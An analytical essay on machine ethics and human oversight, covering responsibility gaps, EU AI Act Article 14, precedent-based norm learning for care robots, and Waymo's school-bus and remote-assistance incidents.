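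### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally about more than safety, without real-time human input. They examine the reasons researchers have given for building such machines and find them all inadequate. They argue that commercial development should stop until someone provides better reasons.

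One of those reasons is that robots will inevitably enter hospitals, homes and battlefields, where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such places without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics, for example. Lives are also at stake when Corti, a computer program, checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but it only informs the operator, who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

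Another reason given for building moral machines is that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. They answer that engineers already prevent harm with guards, sensors and limits on where people use a machine, and that calling a safe machine "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them. They reply similarly to the claim that complex robots are too unpredictable to program in advance. People may not be able to predict a Go-playing program's next move, but this is harmless because the program can only play Go.

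Formosa and Ryan answer with a scale that they take from the philosopher James Moor:

1. Ethical impact agents are machines whose effects matter morally, such as a kettle that can burn someone.
2. Implicit ethical agents have safe or honest behaviour built in, like a cash machine that dispenses the right amount.
3. Explicit ethical agents represent moral considerations and use them to judge new situations.
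4. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

They read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as wanting engineers to stop at level 2, but they defend level 3 for at least some purposes. Their simplest example is a car that faces an unavoidable crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because its program aims to maximise happiness. They call its ethics simplistic and leave open whether anyone should build it, but they think engineers probably could. Since such a car has no consciousness, they can make their case without settling what full moral agency requires. They answer the objection that people disagree about ethics by arguing that people agree about a good deal of it, and that medicine and war have broadly agreed principles that a specialised machine could use.

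Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that these machines are not inevitable, and the Corti arrangement would suit a ward where the robot can call a nurse. But a machine limited to safety can still face moral conflicts. A care robot built only for safety would always stay with a patient at risk of falling, however much he wanted privacy. Its designer would have ranked safety above privacy without writing down either norm. Level 3 at least requires somebody to state the considerations, which gives the patient something specific to object to.

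### Danaher's case for leaving some choices unowned

Most writers on the subject agree that somebody should answer for what machines do, but in 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this difficult. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the fault to its designer or operator, but a machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither specified. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly answer for it. Philosophers have mostly tried to close such gaps or show that they don't exist. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome them.

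Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, conflicts in which one obligation or value has to give way and the decision leaves a moral stain. He borrows a comparison from Bernard Williams. Someone who remembers marrying on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the first belief. Someone who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, may still regret missing New York. Williams held that conflicts of obligation resemble the conflict of desires. Danaher thinks tragic choices are everywhere, because people have many values that don't reduce to one scale, and because each person is unique, so helping one person doesn't cancel what is owed to another.

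This takes a side in the dispute about moral dilemmas. Danaher's fallback argument is that the choices can cause distress even if they only seem tragic or leave people unsure. That shows that people need ways of coping, but it less clearly shows that nobody should answer for the outcome, since someone can feel torn and still choose badly.

He describes three ways of coping:

- Illusionism means persuading oneself that nothing was lost. People who say they care about the climate keep flying, and find reasons why the two don't conflict. This spares them distress and indecision, but it depends on ignoring the truth and can collapse when the conflict keeps returning.
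- Delegation means letting someone or something else choose. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can ask an arbitrator and accept the verdict in place of their own reasoning. The cost may fall on whoever takes over the task, as it does on the content moderators who view traumatic material so that other users of social media needn't. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.
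- "Responsibilisation" is his word for making the choice oneself and living with it. It develops moral character, but people are quick to blame. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated system takes the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent.

Machines change the balance because they can take over a tragic choice without suffering for it. Danaher claims that people get this benefit only if they accept the responsibility gap. If a hospital hands a choice to a machine and everyone still blames the doctor, she has gained nothing. So people must say beforehand that the choice is not hers to make, which makes it wrong to blame her afterwards.

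He limits the claim to tragic choices and to machines that are reliable and take account of the values in conflict. He thinks it is safe to assume that machines built with present technology feel no distress, and the claim depends on that assumption. He also requires that people keep enough decisions for themselves to maintain their moral abilities.

### Does the burden disappear or move?

Danaher considers four objections. The first is that a lottery would do the same job. Three sailors on a raft that holds only two can draw lots without judging anyone's worth. He agrees that lotteries suit some cases, but a health service dividing its budget between hospitals wants a decision that weighs many unequal considerations. Somebody still has to supply the weights or the material from which a program learns them.

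The second objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who thinks that people who delegate keep all their responsibility. Hospital managers would be responsible if they allocated resources themselves and something went wrong, so it is hard to see why letting a machine choose the allocation should excuse them.

Danaher gives three replies. A decision to delegate can be blameless even if making the choice would not have been, and the point of an arbitrator is to separate the two. Awareness of the tragedy should make people slower to blame the managers for delegating. Finally, perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the outcome in the first place.

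The comparison with the arbitrator supports Danaher less than he suggests. The farmers no longer have to defend the division of the field because responsibility has moved to the arbitrator. He can still explain the division, and they can complain if he took a bribe. Danaher's last reply is stronger, but if it is unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, people could stop blaming the managers, with or without a machine. His best answer is that guilt and blame are too ingrained for people to give them up so easily, and that machines might break the habit.

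The third objection is that companies will use machines to hide their own part in a harm. Danaher takes an example from Alan Rubel and colleagues, in which Facebook denied responsibility for letting advertisers target antisemitic groups and pointed to the complexity of its algorithm. He wants people to ask openly, before delegating, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. If unexpected harm follows, an insurance fund could pay the victims without finding anyone liable.

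The insurance proposal shows that different people can bear different parts of responsibility. Danaher cites a 2020 European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes five responsibility gaps. The table applies them to a care robot that stays with a humiliated patient because the hospital ranked safety above privacy.

| Gap | What would be missing | Who could still supply it |
|---|---|---|
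| Accountability | Someone to give a public account of the harm | Whoever approved the ranking |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Perhaps nobody, if the ranking was reasonable |
| Compensation | Someone to pay damages | An insurance fund |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to see that the robot limits harm | The manufacturer and the hospital |
| Virtue | Someone disposed to take responsibility for what the robot does | Designers and staff |

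Danaher makes a good case for holding nobody culpable after some tragic choices. His case doesn't extend to accountability, because the patient can reasonably ask why safety came first even if nobody was wrong to prioritize it.

The last objection is that machines make the burden heavier, because a designer has to state in code a trade-off between kinds of fairness that a judge can leave vague. Danaher concedes that this can happen, but replies that designers can also build opaque systems, which combine many considerations without showing how much each one counted. He thinks this opacity may be a virtue in tragic cases. That view is hard to reconcile with his condition that the machine must take proper account of the conflicting values. People could test an opaque system's verdicts, but they would have to decide which verdicts were acceptable, and so would be making the trade-off themselves.

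Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, gives a further reason to think that the choice stays with people. Even if a self-driving car's sensors could establish exactly whom each manoeuvre would injure and how badly, an engineer could still be unsure what the car ought to do. Cox calls this normative uncertainty. Building the car usually means fixing its objective anyway. Cox objects to simply picking an objective, because that ignores how much is at stake if the choice is wrong.

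Cox's argument also limits what we can expect from human decision-makers. A judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about what she ought to do often cannot give an explanation that matches how she reached her verdict. Putting a person in charge therefore provides someone to question, but her answers may be incomplete.

A nurse may be spared some guilt if a machine's ranking of obligations settles whether her patient's privacy or his safety comes first, and that is a benefit. But whoever wrote or approved the ranking must then justify the choice, and their duty is greater than the nurse's would have been because one ranking applies to thousands of cases.

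### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification and AI used for safety in certain products. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, and both should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

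As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

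None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. Article 14 will now apply from two dates:

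- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the uses in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product safety laws in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

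The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I listing products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the plan to put equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead. A care robot's legal position could therefore depend on whether it counts as machinery or a medical device.

Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but not that a person settle conflicts between norms. A robot that ranks safety above privacy and acts on its own can comply if a nurse can understand, override and stop it. The article also doesn't expressly require the robot to report that two norms conflicted, and if the robot applies its ranking as designed, there is no malfunction for the nurse to notice.

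The law comes closest to requiring a human decision in remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. These people check whether the system has identified the right person, but they don't have to decide whether an obligation to protect the public outweighs that person's privacy.

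The designer must still decide what counts as a safe state, since halting is no help to a patient who is about to fall.

The power to override also limits the relief Danaher hopes for. A nurse who can reverse the robot's decision to stay has a choice again, and the patient may blame her if she lets the decision stand. She could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, held responsible for a ranking that she didn't write and may have had only seconds to question.

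## How can human decisions be built into the machine's reasoning?

The nurse could defend the robot's ranking more easily if she had helped decide it. Researchers have described in some detail two ways to involve people in such decisions, and both apply to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. In one, a group of people thinks through the conflict and writes rules for the robot before it enters service. In the other, people rule on individual cases as they arise, and the robot reasons from those rulings as a court reasons from precedents.

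### Mapping the decision in advance

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) describe the rule-writing method in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. Their main tool is the decision ladder, a diagram that breaks a decision into stages. It builds on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of human behaviour:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised and automatic.
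- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a familiar kind of situation.
- Knowledge-based behaviour compares options and predicts their consequences, because past experience is not enough.

The left side of the ladder goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker weighs the options against her goals. The right side goes down through the state she wants to reach, the tasks and the procedures, to the action. Experts take shortcuts across the ladder and climb to the top only when a situation is unfamiliar.

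For the care robot, the stages are as follows:

1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the user that her medicine is due.
2. She refuses it.
3. The robot checks whether the medicine is critical to her health, as insulin is for someone with diabetes and a vitamin tablet is not.
4. It registers a conflict between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm.
5. It looks up which of the two takes priority in this situation.
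6. It gives her the medicine or stands down.

People do the knowledge-based work behind step 5 beforehand, and the robot carries out the choice they have made. Townsend and colleagues write that "it is not the agent that makes the moral choice".

They justify this division partly by claiming that autonomous agents cannot yet do knowledge-based processing. That claim is doubtful now that language models can list options and predict consequences, but the method doesn't depend on it. A hospital could want people to decide whether respecting autonomy or avoiding harm takes priority, even if the robot could decide this itself.

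The people who set it should imagine themselves behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which this exercise led people to reason more in terms of fairness. The exercise might well help a busy nurse consider the robot from a patient's point of view. But it won't settle the conflict, because someone who knows she might be the patient can still care more about her independence than her health, or the reverse.

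### Four rules for a refused medicine

The people then write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". The "unless" part is a defeater, which states when the rule does not hold. A second version of the ladder adds two considerations, urgency and repeated refusal, and yields four rules:

| Rule | Medicine | Further condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical | Urgency is high, as with an asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls support immediately |
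| 2 | Critical | Urgency is moderate or low, as with an antibiotic | Stands off for two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| 3 | Not critical | None | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| 4 | Not critical | Refusals have reached a limit, such as ten in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

Rule 2 is an exception to rule 1, and rule 4 is an exception to rule 3. Townsend and colleagues translate each pair into SLEEC, a formal language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, and change "immediately" to "within 1 minute".

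The translation also changes rule 2. In the code, the exception applies only when urgency is below medium, so a critical medicine of medium urgency falls under rule 1 and the robot gives it at once. "Stand off for two hours" has become "within two hours", which allows the robot to act after five minutes. These are small errors in an illustration and are easy to correct, but the robot would follow the code, and a nurse who had approved the English sentences would not know that the code was different.

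Townsend and colleagues worked out the example themselves, and no nurses, doctors or patients took part in deciding these priorities. They leave gathering stakeholders' views to future work, for which they recommend semi-structured interviews. The study shows that their method can turn a trade-off into executable rules, but not that real stakeholders would agree on the trade-off or find the ladder helpful.

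Interviews might have exposed an important gap in the four rules, which don't take into account whether the user understands what she is refusing. If a competent patient refuses insulin that she needs urgently, rule 1 requires the robot to give it to her within a minute. The principle that the Andersons' program learned from ethicists implies that the robot should not give it to her, because the principle provides no reason to challenge a fully autonomous refusal.

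Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that people have thought of every defeater, only that they can add more later. They warn against permanently ranking harm above autonomy, since a harm may be negligible while the infringement of autonomy is grave. Their example is deliberately simple. Real cases may require the robot to judge the user's emotional or cognitive state, and the model leaves out whether patients would trust it. They also don't claim that the choices people make by this method are morally correct.

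### Learning norms one ruling at a time

A patient's competence is easy to add to the rules once somebody has thought of it, but in the second design nobody has to think of it until a competent patient refuses her medicine.

*Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) describes how machines can acquire norms as an open question in computer science. People can write norms by hand in a logical language, or a program can learn them from data, but each approach lacks some desirable property, such as scalability or transparency. Canavotto and Horty combine the two. As Canavotto explains in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), their approach copies how common-law courts follow precedent. In their main example, which Chroust (2025) describes in *From Cases to Decisions through ASP*, a robot childminder uses the parents' earlier decisions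 to decide whether a child may stay up past bedtime. The parents could supply these decisions in a questionnaire, or the robot could observe the family for several days.

Horty's account of the common law explains the appeal of this. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, he argues that courts are best thought of as generating a shared ranking of reasons, rather than as making and changing rules. Each court adds to the ranking by deciding the case in front of it, and nobody has to write down the whole ranking or even hold it in mind.

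The formal version is the reason model of precedent. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, defines its parts for a court that must find for one of two sides. Applied to a robot that must either give a medicine or leave the patient alone, they are:

- A factor is a relevant fact that always favours the same side. "The medicine is critical" favours giving it.
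- A reason is a set of factors that all favour one side. Adding a factor to a reason can make it stronger but never weaker.
- A ruling records the factors present in a case, the outcome, and the reason for the outcome, which need not include every factor on the winning side.
- A ruling creates a priority. The reason it cites, and any stronger reason for the same side, outranks every set of opposing factors present in the case.

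The rulings are consistent if no two reasons outrank each other. People making a new ruling may choose any outcome and reason that keep the whole collection consistent.

### Three patients

For example, two factors favour giving a patient a medicine: it is critical, and she needs it urgently. Three factors favour leaving her alone: she refuses it, she is competent to decide, and it made her ill last time.

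In the first case, a confused patient refuses a critical medicine. A nurse decides that the robot should give it because it is critical, so critical need now outranks refusal in the robot's reasoning.

In the second case, a competent patient refuses a critical medicine. The first ruling doesn't bind the nurse on duty, because competence was not a factor in that case. She rules that the robot should leave the patient alone, because a competent person has refused. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case. The two rulings are consistent, since the first ranks critical need above refusal alone and the second ranks refusal and competence together above critical need. If the second nurse had given refusal as her only reason, the two rulings would have ranked refusal and critical need in opposite orders, and the model would not have allowed hers.

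In the third case, a competent patient refuses a critical medicine that made her ill last time. Nobody has ruled on this combination, but the second ruling established that a competent patient's refusal outranks critical need. The earlier illness is a further reason not to give the medicine, so the robot respects her refusal without needing to ask anyone.

Together the two rulings work like a norm with a defeater, although nobody wrote that norm: when the medicine is critical, give it unless a competent patient refuses. This method is also more cautious than using the principles that GenEth and the Andersons' other programs learn, which generalise beyond their training cases. Here the robot acts without asking only if any other verdict would contradict somebody's ruling.

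### When should the robot ask?

Canavotto proves that, in any new case, the earlier rulings either require one outcome, require the other, or permit both. This gives a designer a simple test for when to involve a person. The robot treats all the factors that favour giving the medicine as a single reason and checks whether the earlier rulings allow a decision based on it. It then does the same for leaving the patient alone. If only one decision is allowed, the robot acts on it. If both are allowed, it asks a person to decide.

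The table applies the test to every patient who refuses a critical medicine, given the two rulings above.

| Urgent? | Competent? | Ill last time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Give it |
| Yes | No | No | Give it |
| No | Yes | No | Leave her alone |
| No | Yes | Yes | Leave her alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| No | No | Yes | Ask |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ask |

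Two rulings thus settle four of the eight situations. Three of the other four are urgent, and a nurse may not answer in time. But a program can list the open situations before any patient is in one, so the nurses can rule on them in advance. Two more rulings could be enough. If the nurses decide that a competent refusal outranks even an urgent critical need, that settles both situations with an urgent need and a competent patient. If they decide that critical need outranks a confused patient's refusal even when the medicine made her ill, that settles the other two. Different rulings might settle fewer situations.

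A situation can be open without being a hard choice in Chang's sense. Most nurses would probably find the last row easy, and it is open only because nobody has ruled on anything like it. Wang's panel of reward models is meant to detect the opposite kind of case, where people have considered the values and no exact trade-off between them is correct. The robot might use both methods and tell the nurse which one prompted the question.

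For open cases, Chroust instead expects the machine to propose its own reasoned decision, which can then serve as a precedent. This may be convenient for bedtimes, but on a hospital ward it would let a robot's unconfirmed decision bind the nurses who came later. A hospital could avoid this by marking such decisions as provisional until a person confirms them.

More seriously, the robot can recognise a new combination of factors but not a factor that is missing from its list. Suppose a competent patient refuses her tablets because she has misread the label and thinks they are somebody else's. If the list has no factor for a mistaken belief, the robot treats her exactly like the second patient and leaves her alone, whereas a nurse would have corrected the mistake.

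The robot also needs to know which of the listed factors are present. The patient's record may show whether a medicine is critical, but her competence has to be judged from such things as whether she can explain what will happen without the medicine. Canavotto and Horty's later paper, *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, develops the idea that earlier decisions on intermediate questions like this can also constrain later ones. The robot could then build up precedents about who counts as competent, as well as about what to do.

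Finally, the model requires each factor to favour the same side in every case. Pain favours giving a painkiller, but it may count against a medicine that causes pain. Townsend and colleagues rely on Shelly Kagan's argument that one can't work out the moral status of an act by adding up the contributions of each factor. The reason model ranks whole sets of factors instead of adding contributions, but it still doesn't allow a factor to change sides. The designer would therefore have to replace "pain" with two narrower factors.

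### When the rulings contradict each other

A hospital's rulings are hard to keep consistent, because different people work different shifts and some rulings will come from records made before anyone used the model. If the collection is already inconsistent, no new ruling can make it consistent, so a robot that could act only when the rulings were consistent would never be permitted to do anything.

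Following a suggestion of Horty's, Canavotto therefore weakens the demand, so that a new ruling only has to avoid adding an inconsistency to those that already exist. She illustrates this with people who have moved abroad and want to change their tax residence. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had also spent only a month there, but she had a permanent job and a local bank account, and she won because of the job. These rulings contradict each other on whether a job outweighs a short stay.

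Mr C now applies. He has a permanent job in the new country and has spent a month there, but he still owns a house in his home country. Mr A's case showed that a job is not enough after such a short stay. Mrs B's case doesn't help Mr C, because she had no house in hers. So he must lose, even though the two precedents had opposite outcomes.

Two nurses who disagree about the same kind of patient would have a similarly limited effect. Suppose one rules that a confused patient must have her medicine because it is critical, and the other rules in an identical case that the robot should leave her alone because she refuses. The next such patient is an open case, so the robot asks. If the need is also urgent, the first ruling still requires the robot to give the medicine, since the second nurse never considered urgency. Canavotto proves that no collection of rulings, however inconsistent, ever requires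 both outcomes in the same case.

When both outcomes are permitted but each would contradict some earlier ruling, she suggests comparing the precedents on each side. One decision is better than another if fewer rulings count against it and at least as many support it. In her example, the test supports deciding for the plaintiff, because three decisions for the plaintiff each have one precedent against them and at least one in favour, while the only decision for the defendant has two against and one in favour. A robot could use this test to ask fewer questions, but the test gives most influence to whoever rules most often. A nurse who worked every weekend could outvote her colleagues even though nobody had decided that she should. It would be safer for the robot to ask a person and show them the conflicting rulings.

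Other ways of modelling precedent have more trouble with contradictions. Under the simpler result model, the reasons behind past decisions don't count, only whether a new case is at least as strong as a decided one. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two precedents conflict under this model and require a third case to be decided both ways. The paper's logic also represents time and jurisdiction. A hospital could use the same kind of information about its own rulings, for instance by letting a consultant's ruling override a junior doctor's, but somebody would again have to choose the ranking.

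### From the model to a program

Chroust, whose thesis is from the Vienna University of Technology, has implemented the model in software using answer set programming, the technique Wright chose for her rightful machines. He also replaces factors that are either present or absent with dimensions that come in degrees. For the robot childminder, a child's protest can range from none, through complaining and crying, to kicking and screaming. A patient's refusal can range from turning her head to pushing the robot away.

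Chroust found several limitations in Horty's version of the model with dimensions and devised a simpler one, which he calls the dimensional reduction model. He compared the two on 20 cases, which he also used to check that his programs gave the results he had worked out by hand. The study shows that a computer can apply the model correctly, but because he generated the cases for the study, it can't show how often real parents would agree with the verdicts or how many questions the robot would ask them in a month.

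Rotolo and colleagues (2025) rebuild case-based reasoning in defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can override weaker ones, to validate AI systems' predictions of court decisions. They pay particular attention to collections of cases that are inconsistent or incomplete. On a ward, the equivalent would be to let a language model suggest what to do and use the logic to check whether the nurses' rulings permit it.

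One could also ask people fewer questions by letting a program estimate the answers. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports a hybrid method that estimates the weight of each reason from training cases and can handle inconsistent data. The method is at least 95 per cent accurate under reasonable conditions, and at least 80 per cent accurate when the training cases are only a small share of all possible cases. But at 80 per cent accuracy, one verdict in five is wrong, and the method gives a verdict even where the reason model would have shown that nobody had decided. This may be acceptable for decisions about bedtimes, but it is not acceptable for decisions about insulin. A sensible compromise would be to show the nurse the estimate as a suggestion.

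### Choosing between panels and precedents

The panel that Townsend and colleagues envisage does most of its work before the robot is switched on. Its members have the difficult task of imagining the cases, but afterwards the nurses on the ward only answer the robot's questions when it calls for support. With precedents, people make rulings over time, about actual patients. The robot should need to ask fewer questions as rulings accumulate, though each new factor can reopen cases that looked settled. If the robot tracked 20 factors, there would be over a million possible combinations. A ward would see only a tiny fraction of them, which is a reason to wait for cases instead of trying to anticipate them all.

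Both designs are fast when they already have an answer. The four rules need only a few comparisons. For precedents, Canavotto found a shortcut for checking a ruling, in which the number of comparisons depends on the number of past rulings. With 100 rulings for each side, it needs at most 300 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would involve 1,048,576 pairs with only ten factors on each side. The delay comes from waiting for a person to answer, and a robot that may face an urgent open case still needs a default. That default could be a rule that a panel has written, so a hospital might reasonably use both designs.

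The two robots also give a patient's family different explanations. The robot with four rules can cite the rule it applied, and the ladder shows which considerations led to it. The robot with precedents can cite a particular nurse's ruling and the reason she gave, and the family can ask her about it. This is closer to what people want from someone responsible for a choice. But the nurse can also be blamed for cases she never saw, because her ruling binds the robot long after her shift.

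One careless reason can do a lot of harm in this system. Suppose the first patient to refuse a critical medicine had been the competent one, and the nurse had told the robot to leave her alone "because she refused", without mentioning competence. Refusal would then outrank critical need. If a confused patient refused the same medicine the next day, the rulings would require the robot to leave her alone too, and the nurse on duty could not rule otherwise without contradicting her colleague. In the courts, a higher court can overrule a bad precedent. A hospital would also need a way to overrule bad rulings, and would have to decide who could use it.

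A panel raises the question of whose judgement counts earlier and more openly, as do the stakeholders in the Jiminy advisor. Townsend and colleagues first list health practitioners, carers and patients as the people to consult, but later write that the stakeholders in this scenario would be medical professionals such as doctors, nurses and carers. The second list omits patients, although the rules trade away their autonomy. The precedent model has the same weakness less visibly, because whoever is on duty usually answers the robot's question, and the patient is represented only by the factor "she refuses".

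## How well do people decide when a machine asks them?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, already runs a service in which machines send questions to whoever is on duty. On the morning of 12 January 2026, one of its empty cars was approaching a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. These details come from preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

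The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It didn't hit anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, presumably with human drivers.

The agent had to decide a factual question: whether the software's existing norm about stopping for school buses applied. The agent did not have to choose between conflicting norms, so the case is weak evidence about how well people settle conflicts of obligation. But the car would have obeyed the law by staying where it was, so the case does show that asking a person can make things worse even when the question has a clear right answer.

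The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. Someone who couldn't see the stop arms might also have chosen "No" if "I can't tell" wasn't an option.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports on an inquiry into seven companies that run or develop self-driving vehicles. All seven said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt seems justified for answers like the one in Austin. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has less evidence for rejecting an answer when it asked because the scene was ambiguous. A designer could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would send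 a stopped car past a possible school bus, since an unnecessary wait would delay the car by only a few seconds and a wrong "No" could kill a child.

### A conflict that the cars settled themselves

A few months earlier, Waymo's cars had faced a real conflict between norms at school buses and settled it without asking anyone. Waymo explained what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. One norm required the cars to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. Another required them not to get in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then began to classify themselves as blocking the bus they had stopped for, so they drove on to get out of its way.

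The new predictions made the conditions of both norms appear to hold at once, although neither norm had changed, and the software prioritized moving over waiting. Waymo knows of 12 resulting citations. Its engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped.

This mistake in design-time input affected far more cars than one agent's answer could. But engineers could study the fault, correct the priority and install the correction everywhere within two weeks, whereas they can't correct an agent's next answer that way.

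The correction may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete. The regulator has yet to determine why. The Austin case suggests that wrong answers from people may be one cause, and no change in priorities would remove it.

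Waymo maintains that its cars still do better around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen there by then. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing their safety also requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus.

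### Seventy people and three thousand cars

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles request help, so nobody outside the companies knows. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gave some other figures in a letter to the senator. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer on average in "a matter of seconds". In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves its question before an agent answers.

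The staffing figure is weak evidence of how often the agents help. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents working nonstop could give about 2.1 million answers a week, or about five for each of Waymo's roughly 400,000 weekly trips. The true number is probably much lower, but the published figures don't rule out frequent help.

Markey's office also compared one-way network delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where half of its agents work. These delays matter a great deal for someone steering a car remotely, but less for someone answering a question, who needs seconds to look at the scene. The agent in the Austin case was also in Michigan, not the Philippines.

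Workload can cause much longer delays. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed replies.

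More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to San Francisco County's transportation authority (SFCTA). At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" and that he did not think the cars' software had failed.

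A company can staff for the average number of requests if they arrive independently, but in a blackout hundreds of cars can send the same request at once. If 1,500 cars had sent requests together and each of 70 agents had taken 20 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about seven minutes. Waymo's response included improving its staffing for major incidents and giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The second change replaces thousands of hurried confirmations with one decision that engineers can make and test beforehand.

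### When the machine suggests the answer

The Austin agent received only a question. Many other systems show a person the machine's recommendation, which can lead to automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that have people supervise government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and argued that the policies can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He also argued that government agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

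A more recent trial suggests that training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on AI and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those with accurate recommendations. The trial was small, and because every doctor had access to recommendations, it can't show how well they would have done without them. But it is a reason not to rely on an overseer's awareness of automation bias, which is one of the EU AI Act's requirements.

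People sometimes make better decisions than the machine they supervise. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which a judge deciding on bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. So a person may add value even when the machine's advice does not improve that person's decisions.

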